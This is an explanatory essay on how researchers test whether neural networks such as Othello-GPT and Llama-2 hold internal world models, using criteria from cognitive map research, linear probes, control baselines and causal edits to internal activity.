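# Testing neural networks for internal world models with criteria from cognitive map research

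## Cognitive maps, world models and lookup tables

A cognitive map is an internal representation of places and the relations between them that can guide behaviour beyond learned routes. The psychologist Edward Tolman coined the term in 1948, in work on how rats find their way through mazes. Tolman believed that a rat learns how the parts of a maze lie in relation to each other, as well as a chain of turns, and so can sometimes reach food by a path it has never taken. Neuroscientists later found neurons in rats and other mammals whose firing depends on where the animal is, and many regard these neurons as the physical basis of the map. Researchers still disagree about what behaviour would prove that an animal has a cognitive map.

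Artificial intelligence has a closely related concept, the world model, which is an internal representation of the state or structure of an environment that a network uses to produce its outputs. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cognitive map as roughly a world model of space.

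Most of the current dispute concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer that gives good directions through a city may have learned how the streets connect, or it may have stored a very large set of responses to familiar inputs. These can be hard to tell apart from its outputs, and researchers who study animals have faced much the same difficulty since Tolman.

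### A grid of sixteen places

Take sixteen places, named A to P, in a 4×4 grid with north at the top:

```
A B C D
E F G H
I J K L
M N O P
```

A traveller can move one step north, south, east or west, provided the step stays on the grid. The four corners allow two moves each, the eight other edge places allow three, and the four inner places allow four. That makes 8 + 24 + 16 = 48 legal pairs of a place and a move.

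Suppose we write walks as text, each with its starting place and then its moves ("A, east, south, south"), and train a transformer on them by next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a sequence, but never the grid itself, and assigns a probability to every item, or token, that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

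A lookup table could succeed at this by pairing each familiar input history with a response, without representing what different histories have in common. It would need a row for every walk. A place has three legal moves on average, and the average number of 20-step walks from a starting place is at least 3 to the power 20, or about 3.5 billion. The exact average is about 14 billion, because walks often pass through the well-connected middle, and each further step more than triples the number of walks.

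A table of places needs only 48 rows. Each row gives a place, a move and the place the move leads to. Looking up A and east gives B, and looking up B and south gives F, so "A, east, south" ends at F. Twenty such lookups locate the traveller after any of the billions of walks. "A, south, east" also ends at F, and from then on the table handles both walks identically, whereas in the table of histories they are two unrelated rows.

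So a map is itself a kind of table, and "map or lookup table?" is a slightly misleading question. What matters is whether the network stores histories, or states and the relations between them. A state here is the situation the world is in at a moment, such as the traveller's place. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the distinction in standard notation. The history at time *t* is the whole record of observations *o* and actions *a*,

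*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

and it grows with every step. The next state depends only on the present state, the action and the environment *e*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*).

On the grid this distribution puts all its probability on a single place.

States and relations can also be stored in more than one form. Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022), in *How to build a cognitive map*, contrast giving each location a unique identifier with giving it a pair of coordinates. The 48-row table uses identifiers, so finding the shortest way from A to P requires searching from neighbour to neighbour. With coordinates, the traveller can subtract one position from the other and get "three east, three south". The difference also appears in language models. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models short statements about, for example,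 who is whose daughter. The larger models could infer unstated relationships, but they mostly stored the separate links and combined them when answering questions, rather than placing everyone in one coordinate system.

### The argument from too many histories

People who credit a network with a world model often reason like this:

1. There are far too many possible histories for the network to have stored a response to each.
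2. The network responds correctly to histories that it never met in training.
3. Therefore the network has a world model.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains that Othello was chosen because it is simpler than chess but still has a tree of possible games too large to memorise. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports a test in which the training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of the tree. The network still chose legal moves in sequences it had never seen. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, puts its success at 99.98% and concludes that it must be doing something other than retrieving answers from a lookup table. A lookup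 table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12.

This much seems right, and it depends mostly on the second premise. A table of histories has no row for an unseen history, however much storage it has. The first premise matters because it makes unseen histories unavoidable, but it fails for small problems. The grid has only 488 three-step walks, counting all sixteen starts, and a network could easily store every one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point with tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They note that a program could predict every board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

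The step to the conclusion is weak because the network could be using a heuristic, a local rule that gives the right response in many cases without representing the whole situation. On the grid, one simple heuristic is to reverse the last move. If the traveller has just gone east, west must be legal. A network that followed only this rule would produce a legal move after every walk of one step or more, including the withheld walks. It would need only a lookup table with four rows, one for each direction of the last move, and would have no information about where the traveller is. *Emergent World Representations* scored Othello-GPT the same way, by checking whether the network's top-ranked next move was legal. Othello has no rule this simple, but the grid example shows that in some environments a network can score perfectly on unseen histories without a map.

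A stricter examiner could ask for all the legal moves. Reversal would then fail, but other rules could help. If the last three north–south moves were all south, the traveller must be in the bottom row and cannot go south again. That rule is never wrong, but it misses cases such as "A, south, south, north, south, south", which also ends in the bottom row. Further rules could cover many of the misses, and each would lower the error rate. If the rules together kept track of the exact net number of moves north or south and east or west, those counts would be coordinates and the rules would have become a map, though there may be no sharp line at which this happens.

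*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore takes the withheld games to rule out memorised sequences, but leaves open whether the network exploits superficial statistics or keeps track of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) infers from the same result only that the network has internalised some regularities in the rules, which is easier to defend than the claim that it has a full model of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examines the network's internals and hypothesises that it works out the board from many independent local rules.

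Yetman considers a related objection, that a network might be a "fuzzy" table, which sorts inputs with shared features into buckets and gives similar responses to inputs in the same bucket. A fuzzy translator that knows "kitten" could handle the unseen word "kitty" because the two share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such buckets are learned representations. This is right, but what the buckets represent matters to whether the network has a map. A bucket for "the last move was east" represents a feature of the history, while a bucket that collected all and only the walks that end at F would represent F.

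*General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from a stronger premise and proves that any agent with bounded regret (a limited shortfall from the best achievable performance) on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose their actions partly at random. The proof computes the environment's transitions from the agent's choices under different goals. An agent that only reversed its last move would fail if asked to go from A to P. But the theorem applies to agents that pursue goals, and a network that continues random walks is not obviously one of them. The theorem also doesn't specify the form in which the agent holds the information.

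In practice, training can produce either result. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained transformers on walks through grids much like this one. The network that learned from random exploration developed a map-like representation, while networks that first learned from goal-directed paths relied on the sequence of directions.

### Narrow and broad definitions

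Some of the disagreement is about words. Tolman's cognitive map, which John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, is a demanding notion because it requires a representation that permits novel shortcuts. They contrasted it with a route, where an animal heads for one landmark after another in a fixed order and may get lost if a landmark is missing. A map holds more information and takes longer to use, but it still works without a few of its landmarks and allows many paths to the same goal.

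Suppose a traveller on the grid has learned to go from A to C only the long way round, through E, I, J, K and G. With only a route, it can repeat those six moves. With a map in the narrow sense, it could go east through B, which it has never visited, and arrive in two moves. Coordinates would be enough to find this shortcut, but a table of places whose rows came only from the traveller's own moves would not, because it would have no row for going east from A.

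The psychologist Charles Gallistel used the term far more broadly, for any record of the large-scale geometry of the surroundings that an animal's nervous system stores and uses to plan movement. This covers, in effect, any representation of space. Under this definition every animal has a cognitive map, even a route counts as one, and the interesting question is what geometry the map preserves. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a bee does and still disagree about whether it has a cognitive map. The narrow definition is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because an animal can often make a new shortcut by simpler means, such as heading for a familiar landmark seen from a new angle.

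"World model" is ambiguous in the same way, but with more intermediate definitions. Zhu's definition, close in spirit to Gallistel's, is a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu notes that in some uses of the term, even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) implicitly contains a world model. Li and colleagues require a non-trivial representation of the present state and do not consider the effects of actions. Pezzulo and colleagues require both hidden states and a transition model that depends on the agent's actions. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) reserves the term for a generative model that can simulate possible futures, including ones that never happen.

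A network that represented "the traveller is at F" but had no information about where a move leads would meet Li and colleagues' criterion but not Pezzulo and colleagues'. The 48-row table, with a procedure for applying it, would meet both. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* makes a similar point using the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale of solar system models, which runs from a table of memorised answers, through a chart of the planets and a clockwork orrery, to a gravitational simulator. Each can answer questions that the one before it cannot. A claim that a network "has a world model" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which questions the model should answer.

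### Looking inside brains and transformers

Behaviour alone often fails to distinguish these possibilities, so researchers also study internal activity. In the rat, they focus on the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in a particular place. A grid cell is an entorhinal neuron that fires at regularly spaced points forming a triangular lattice over the environment. Whittington and colleagues compare place cells to identifiers and grid cells to coordinates, because a new location needs a new place cell, while the existing lattice extends to cover it. The grid-cell system updates through path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by summing its own movements. This lets the animal head straight home in the dark.

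A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions. The layers read from and add to a vector at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Any representation of the traveller's location must be somewhere in this activity.

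Researchers have two main tools for finding it. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as position, from the network's internal activity, much as a neuroscientist estimates a rat's position from the firing of its place cells. An intervention edits that activity to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, if the traveller is at F, where all four moves are legal, an experimenter could edit the residual stream until the probe's reading changes to A and check whether the network stops outputting north and west. Edits this precise are far harder to make in a living brain.

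### Eight criteria

The two fields between them supply eight criteria for a map:

1. Decodable position: an observer can read the current state from internal activity.
2. Causal use: a change to the activity that encodes the state changes behaviour in the way the new state requires.
3. Novel shortcuts: the animal or network takes an efficient path that it has never taken before and that simpler mechanisms cannot explain.
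4. Latent learning: experience without reward or immediate use improves performance once a new goal makes it useful.
5. Consistency across routes: histories that end in the same state lead to the same expectations about what can follow.
6. Remapping: neurons change which places they fire for, or how strongly they fire, when the environment or context changes, while knowledge of the structure that environments share carries over.
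7. Vector coding: internal activity represents the distance and direction from oneself to an object, a boundary or a goal.
8. Successor structure: the representation of each state reflects how often every other state is likely to follow it, with visits in the near future counting for more.

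## What it shows that position can be decoded

An animal or a network meets the first criterion if an observer can read its current state from its internal activity. The observer is usually a linear probe,

*y* = *Wh* + *b*.

Here *h* is a vector of internal activity, such as the residual stream at one token or the firing rates of a hundred neurons, and *y* is the estimated position. Experimenters fit *W* and *b* to examples where the true position is known. Most use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, λ‖*W*‖². They keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the position from other information in *h*.

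Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples. The residual stream of a large language model may have 8,192 entries, which gives the probe 8,192 weights for each coordinate. With fewer examples than that, the probe can generally fit any coordinates, including random ones. Experimenters therefore test it on examples left out of the fitting, and the choice of those examples matters.

Suppose a network trained on the 4×4 grid represents each place by an identifier of sixteen numbers, with a 1 in the slot for that place and 0 everywhere else. A probe fitted on walks to all sixteen places can store each place's coordinates in the matching column of *W* and decode every new walk correctly. But if the experimenter leaves out the walks that end at F, the training data don't determine F's column, and the probe's estimate for F is just the constant *b*. If the network used coordinates instead,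 walks to any three places not in a line would be enough to fit a probe that decodes the other thirteen correctly. So held-out walks test whether the activity identifies the place, and held-out places test whether it also reflects how the places are laid out.

The usual score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²,

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the probe's estimate for held-out example *i* and *ȳ* is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

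*R*² can be high even when the network's activity carries only coarse information about position. If the grid's columns are numbered 1 to 4 and the activity distinguishes only the western half from the eastern half, the best probe predicts 1.5 for the west and 3.5 for the east. Along one row, its squared errors add up to 1, compared with 5 for guessing the average, so *R*² is 0.8 even though the probe can't tell column 1 from column 2. *R*² also doesn't measure whether the network uses the information or whether the information was already in the input.

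### Geography in a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 family of language models. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, with separate sets for the United States and New York City. They also collected three sets of dated items, such as historical figures. They ran each name through the model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

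For held-out places, linear probes on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, predicted location with an *R*² of 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. The *R*² for years of death was 0.84. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, raised the world score only to 0.93, which suggested that the linear probe missed little. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", while noting that a map of fixed positions is not a model of how the world changes.

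Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that the result could mislead if the network had only a separate signal for each country, such as "this is in France". A probe could multiply each signal by that country's average coordinates and so put every town at the centre of its country. It would then have learned the geometry from its training labels rather than from the network. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for real coordinates, and conceded that a hierarchy of regional labels might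 also produce it.

The country problem is larger than the 2023 results suggested. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculates that giving every place the average coordinates of its country would score 0.96 to 0.97 on the same data, higher than the score for any of the Llama-2 models. This is the same problem as in the half-grid example, on a larger scale. Barenholtz also held out whole continents. With Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter model, *R*² on those continents fell below zero, and the median longitude error for the Americas was about 150 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when the held-out places were chosen at random. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained on almost no places west of the Atlantic has to extrapolate a long way, but a network that encoded true coordinates linearly would pass it.

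The network may also store position in a form that a linear probe captures badly. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that it uses a mesh of reference points at several scales. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used their data to fit curved features for place and date in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The same probe on word vectors

Barenholtz argues mainly by comparison with static word embeddings. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. They have no layers that process a name in context, so if a probe finds latitude in these vectors, that information must come from patterns of word use.

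The first version of the paper used 100 large cities, a fifth of them held out. GloVe gave an *R*² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude, and Word2Vec gave 0.66 and 0.87. Scores were lower for the birth years of 194 historical figures, from Homer to Stephen Hawking, at 0.48 and 0.52. The average error was about 350 years, so the probe could separate antiquity from modern times but couldn't usefully date individuals. Probes for elevation, population and income per head mostly did worse than guessing the average, so the method can't recover arbitrary facts about a city.

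Vocabulary partly explains why position can be decoded. The vectors of hot cities lie closer to those of "dengue" and "coconut", while those of cold cities lie closer to "skiing" and, less obviously, "chemist". A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" correlates with latitude at 0.61.

Twenty famous test cities are not a fair match for thousands of obscure lakes and railway stations, and the revised version of the paper runs the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own names:

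| Source of the vectors | *R*² for world coordinates |
|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the words in the name | 0.56 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 |

The gap is much wider than the city results implied. But averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a name, since "Lake of the Ozarks" becomes a blend of "lake", "of", "the" and "Ozarks". For the subset of places that have them, static vectors trained for whole entities reach about 0.8. Another early result was also weaker on the larger data. Among the 100 cities, removing the 20 dimensions most associated with country names cut GloVe's latitude score from 0.71 to 0.30. On the larger set, the same removal lowered the score of 0.47 by about 0.10, so the geographic signal is more widely spread than it first appeared.

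Finding the coordinates of held-out places with a linear probe is not good evidence that a model has built something beyond word associations. Barenholtz's result shows that a linear probe can do the same with word vectors.

The result leaves open whether Llama-2 has something more. Its scores are higher, but Barenholtz points out that more training text and the ability to tell one Paris from another could account for that. Positions within a single country are more informative. Barenholtz subtracted everything that a place's country could predict from the 7-billion-parameter model's activity, then fitted a new probe to what remained. Within countries, the probe's estimates correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. Also subtracting what static word vectors could predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some information about where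 places lie inside a country, and averaged word vectors account for only a modest part of it. Finer regional labels might account for the rest.

A defender of the original claim could also accept the comparison and say that GloVe has a rough map too. If decodable coordinates were enough for a world model, GloVe would have one, even though it is a fixed list of word vectors. Gallistel's broad definition counts any stored record of large-scale geometry as a map if an animal uses it to plan movement. GloVe would meet the geometry condition but not the use condition, because it doesn't answer questions or choose routes.

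### Control tasks and selectivity

A different check measures how much the probe itself can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with parts of speech. Their probes took the vector that ELMo, a language model from 2018, computed for a word in a sentence, and labelled the word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only word by word. They then defined

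selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy.

A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Although the second probe was very slightly more accurate on the real task, it could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

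Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, adapted the idea to geography. They shuffled the true coordinates among the places, fitted the probe to the shuffled data, and reported

1 − (error on the true coordinates / error on the shuffled coordinates).

An error of 10 degrees on the true coordinates and 40 on the shuffled ones would give 0.75.

The control is less informative here than it is for grammar. Common words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and reuse it when the word appears in the test. If each place appears only once, the probe cannot have memorised random coordinates for the places in the test, so the control scores near chance and the comparison adds little to an *R*² on held-out places.

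The control is more useful on the grid, where the same sixteen places recur in every set of walks, but a low score is easy to misread. If the network represents places by identifiers, a probe can fit random coordinates as easily as true ones. Selectivity is then zero, even though the network has tracked the traveller perfectly and lacks only a representation of the layout. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its probing method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe was selective. The paper questions whether the probe alone explains the accuracy on random labels, since the representation may contain information that makes them easy to learn.

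### A network that copies its input

Neither held-out places nor control tasks would reveal that a network is given position as input. Suppose the traveller on the grid carries a satellite receiver that supplies the traveller's coordinates to the network, and the first layer passes them on unchanged. A probe on that layer would score a perfect *R*² on held-out places, although the network did not compute the position itself.

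Li and colleagues designed part of their definition for such cases. Let α be the process that turns the world *W* into the network's input *X*. Split the network in two, so that *f*₁ turns the input into internal activity *Z* and *f*₂ turns that activity into the output *Y*. The activity contains a world model *M* if there are a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, and a simple description φ of the world such that

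*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

for every state *w* of the world, at least approximately. In other words, reading the network gives the same answer as looking at the world. The copying network satisfies this, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- The model is learned if no function as simple as *g* can compute *M* directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no function that simple can compute *M* from the output.
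- It is causal if *M* determines some aspect of the output that varies.

The copying network fails the first of these, because the linear map that decodes position from its activity works equally well on its input. If the network also outputs the coordinates, its model isn't emergent either. But the model would then be causal, since the output depends entirely on the coordinates, so the network would pass a test of causal use alone.

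On the grid, whether a network meets the "learned" condition can depend on which description of the state the experimenter probes for. In a walk such as "A, east, south", the traveller's final coordinates are those of A plus one step for each move. That is a weighted sum of the items in the text, so a linear probe can read the coordinates from the raw input without any network. The coordinates would therefore not count as learned even if a transformer computed them by real path integration. Identifiers would count, because no weighted sum gives 1 for both "A, east, south" and "A, south, east", which end at F, and 0 for both "A, east, east" and "A, south, south", which don't. Othello largely avoids the problem because each move flips discs that earlier moves placed, so the board is not a simple sum of the moves.

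Li and colleagues also apply the condition to Gurnee and Tegmark's result. They think more work is needed to show that the map in Llama-2 is learned, since word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography. This objection differs somewhat from the one about copying, because it concerns how much Llama-2 did with its training text beyond picking up these statistics. The string "Lake of the Ozarks" contains no latitude, so Llama-2 must have picked up the answer from its training text rather than copied it from its input.

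### Place-like units in vision networks

Researchers who record from the hippocampus face a version of the copying problem, because what an animal sees depends on where it is. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and colleagues built a virtual laboratory room and took pictures facing 24 directions from each point on a 17×17 grid. They gave the pictures to networks that were designed to recognise objects and had never had to navigate. Then they fitted linear decoders for location, heading and distance to the nearest wall, and tested the decoders on pictures from locations left out of the fitting.

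Decoders fitted on only 30% of the locations did far better than guesses that ignored the picture. So did decoders fitted to untrained networks with random weights. Many units also met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when the animal faces a particular way) and border cells (which fire near walls). Removing the most place-like units barely affected the decoding of location, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues concluded that such cells may arise in any sufficiently complex system and may play no special part in navigation.

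The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews. One reviewer found the argument convincing and expected many neuroscientists to sympathise with it, but the other two thought the conclusion went well beyond the results. One of these two noted that most of the tuned units depended on heading as well as location, so they may have been responding to particular views, whereas many place cells in the brain fire whichever way the animal is facing. The same reviewer objected that the paper never compared its units quantitatively with recordings from animals, and that the case for place cells rests partly on experiments that manipulate them. The other critic pointed out that place cells and head-direction cells persist in the dark, where a network that relies on pictures would have no useful input. Luo and colleagues replied that they meant their networks as null models, to show what researchers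 must rule out before making claims about special cell types, and not as a theory of the brain.

The work is persuasive as a null model. It shows that place-like firing and decodable position are weak evidence by themselves, since random weights can produce both, though it doesn't show that a rat's place cells are a by-product of vision. The likely reason is that nearby viewpoints give similar pictures, and even an untrained network preserves much of that similarity. Luo and colleagues didn't report a decoder on the raw pixels, so it's hard to say how much the networks added. Recordings in darkness are better evidence because they remove the visual input. If the cells still fire in the right places, the animal must be using something else, such as path integration.

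### What a decoding result has to beat

No particular value of *R*² makes a decoding result convincing. A score of 0.5 could be impressive for a quantity that nothing else predicts. For world coordinates, even 0.91 is lower than the score from simply predicting the average coordinates of each place's country. The useful figure is the margin over simpler explanations, measured with the same probe on the same held-out places.

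One baseline is a probe on the raw input. For coordinates on the grid, a probe on the moves themselves is already perfect, so no transformer could do better, and the experimenter would have to probe for something else. Another baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech using an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, compared with 97.2% for a trained layer, so training added only 0.9 percentage points. For language models, a third baseline is simple statistics of the training text. Barenholtz recommends reporting results from static embeddings alongside every decoding result, which takes little compute and needs no access to the model.

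A probe that could succeed by reading only a coarse label, such as country, needs a more specific control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for a different problem. Its probes predict whether patching a given hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same point in the chain, and all 50 of its main probes still beat this control. The geographic equivalent would be to shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country. A probe that reads only the country would do about as well on the shuffled coordinates as on the real ones.

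An even more informative test, as Barenholtz suggests, would use a place whose location conflicts with its word associations. An experimenter could describe an invented village in Patagonia with a French name. Word associations would pull the probe's estimate towards France, but if the network represents where the village is, the probe should place it in Patagonia.

A network could pass all of these tests without using what the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which one part of the activity contains a world model and later layers use only the rest. Gurnee and Tegmark were aware of this and took a first step beyond decoding. They fixed the value of a single neuron that tracked release dates in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. This changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had appeared.

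## Whether the network uses the map it contains

Experimenters test the second criterion, causal use, by editing the network's internal activity while leaving the input text unchanged. If the network uses the information the probe reads, its output should fit the edited state rather than the real one.

An edit has to change the output in the specific way the map implies, because almost any damage would change it somehow. Moving the represented traveller from F to A on the 4×4 grid, for example, should remove only north and west from the predicted moves, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Even in a network that uses its map, an edit from F to G should leave the next prediction unchanged, because F and G both allow all four moves. Later predictions should differ, because a traveller can go east twice from F but only once from G. A network that represented only affordances (the moves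 possible in a given state) would respond correctly to the edit from F to A, but its later predictions would not distinguish G from F.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour. A list of past moves therefore shows which squares are full, but doesn't directly show the current colour of the disc on each.

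Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves ("E3, D3, C5") and predicts the next one. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% before training.

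The researchers first fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only modestly better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%.

The researchers then used these non-linear probes to edit the board. To turn the disc on E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the residual stream *x* at the latest move in small steps:

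*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*.

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *B*′ is the desired board, *L* measures the mismatch between them, and α is the step size. The method works like training the probe, except that it changes the activity and keeps the probe's weights fixed. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activity from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer turned the disc back to its old colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers, ending with the last.

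They tried this on 1,000 boards that could arise in play and 1,000 that could not. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal squares among them plus the legal squares missing from them. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal square in the top *N* displaces a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edited boards had none.

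The results on unreachable boards are hard to explain if the network's activity contains only a compressed list of the moves. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out that this might be the case, with a non-linear probe computing the position from the list. An edit could then succeed by altering the list, but no list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board.

The same technique can show which squares matter to a prediction. The researchers edited one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the move the network rated most likely fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, squares that didn't affect legality also mattered, as one would expect if that network was predicting good moves.

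### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty.

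Given whose turn it is, the two sets of labels carry the same information, but converting between them is not linear. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. Othello-GPT had encoded the board in a simple form, but the earlier researchers had looked for a different one.

With linear probes, the edit needs only one addition at each layer:

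*x*′ = *x* + α*p*.

The vector *p* is the probe's direction for the desired content of a square, such as "E6 is mine", and α sets the size of the push. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by pushing towards "empty", and found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", which they subtracted. They used the same measure of error:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
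| Change who owns a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board late in the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the "just flipped" signal | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Editing with a vector is better evidence than the gradient edits, because the direction for a given square and content is the same in every game. The moves that become legal when E6 changes hands depend on the rest of the board, so a vector that acted directly on the output, raising the probability of the same moves each time, would give wrong predictions in most games. Later layers must be combining information about the edited square with information about the others.

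Nanda and colleagues also compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often towards the end. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Yet edits to the board still worked. The network seems to use its board alongside other methods, so a successful edit doesn't show that it uses only the board.

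### Other networks: chess and mazes

Architectures other than Othello-GPT's also learn to represent the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This similarity is evidence about what the networks represent, but not about whether they use it.

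The training data was a bigger worry. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the linear method had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

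Karvonen edited the map by finding a piece that the network was about to move and subtracting the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations. In 5,000 positions, the share of moves that were legal with that piece removed from the board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The increase is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the unedited network's illegal moves are moves of the deleted piece. An edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would also raise this share.

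Karvonen also reports that only 85.4% of the moves made after the edit were legal on the original board. So at least 6.6% were legal on the edited board but not on the original one, typically because another piece moved into the vacated square. Discouraging one piece from moving would not produce those moves. However, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct to the probe.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examined something closer to a map. The researchers trained transformers to write out the path through a maze, given a start, a target and a list of the connections between neighbouring squares. They then isolated features for individual connections with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching on the feature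 for a connection that the maze lacked could make the transformer write a path through the wall.

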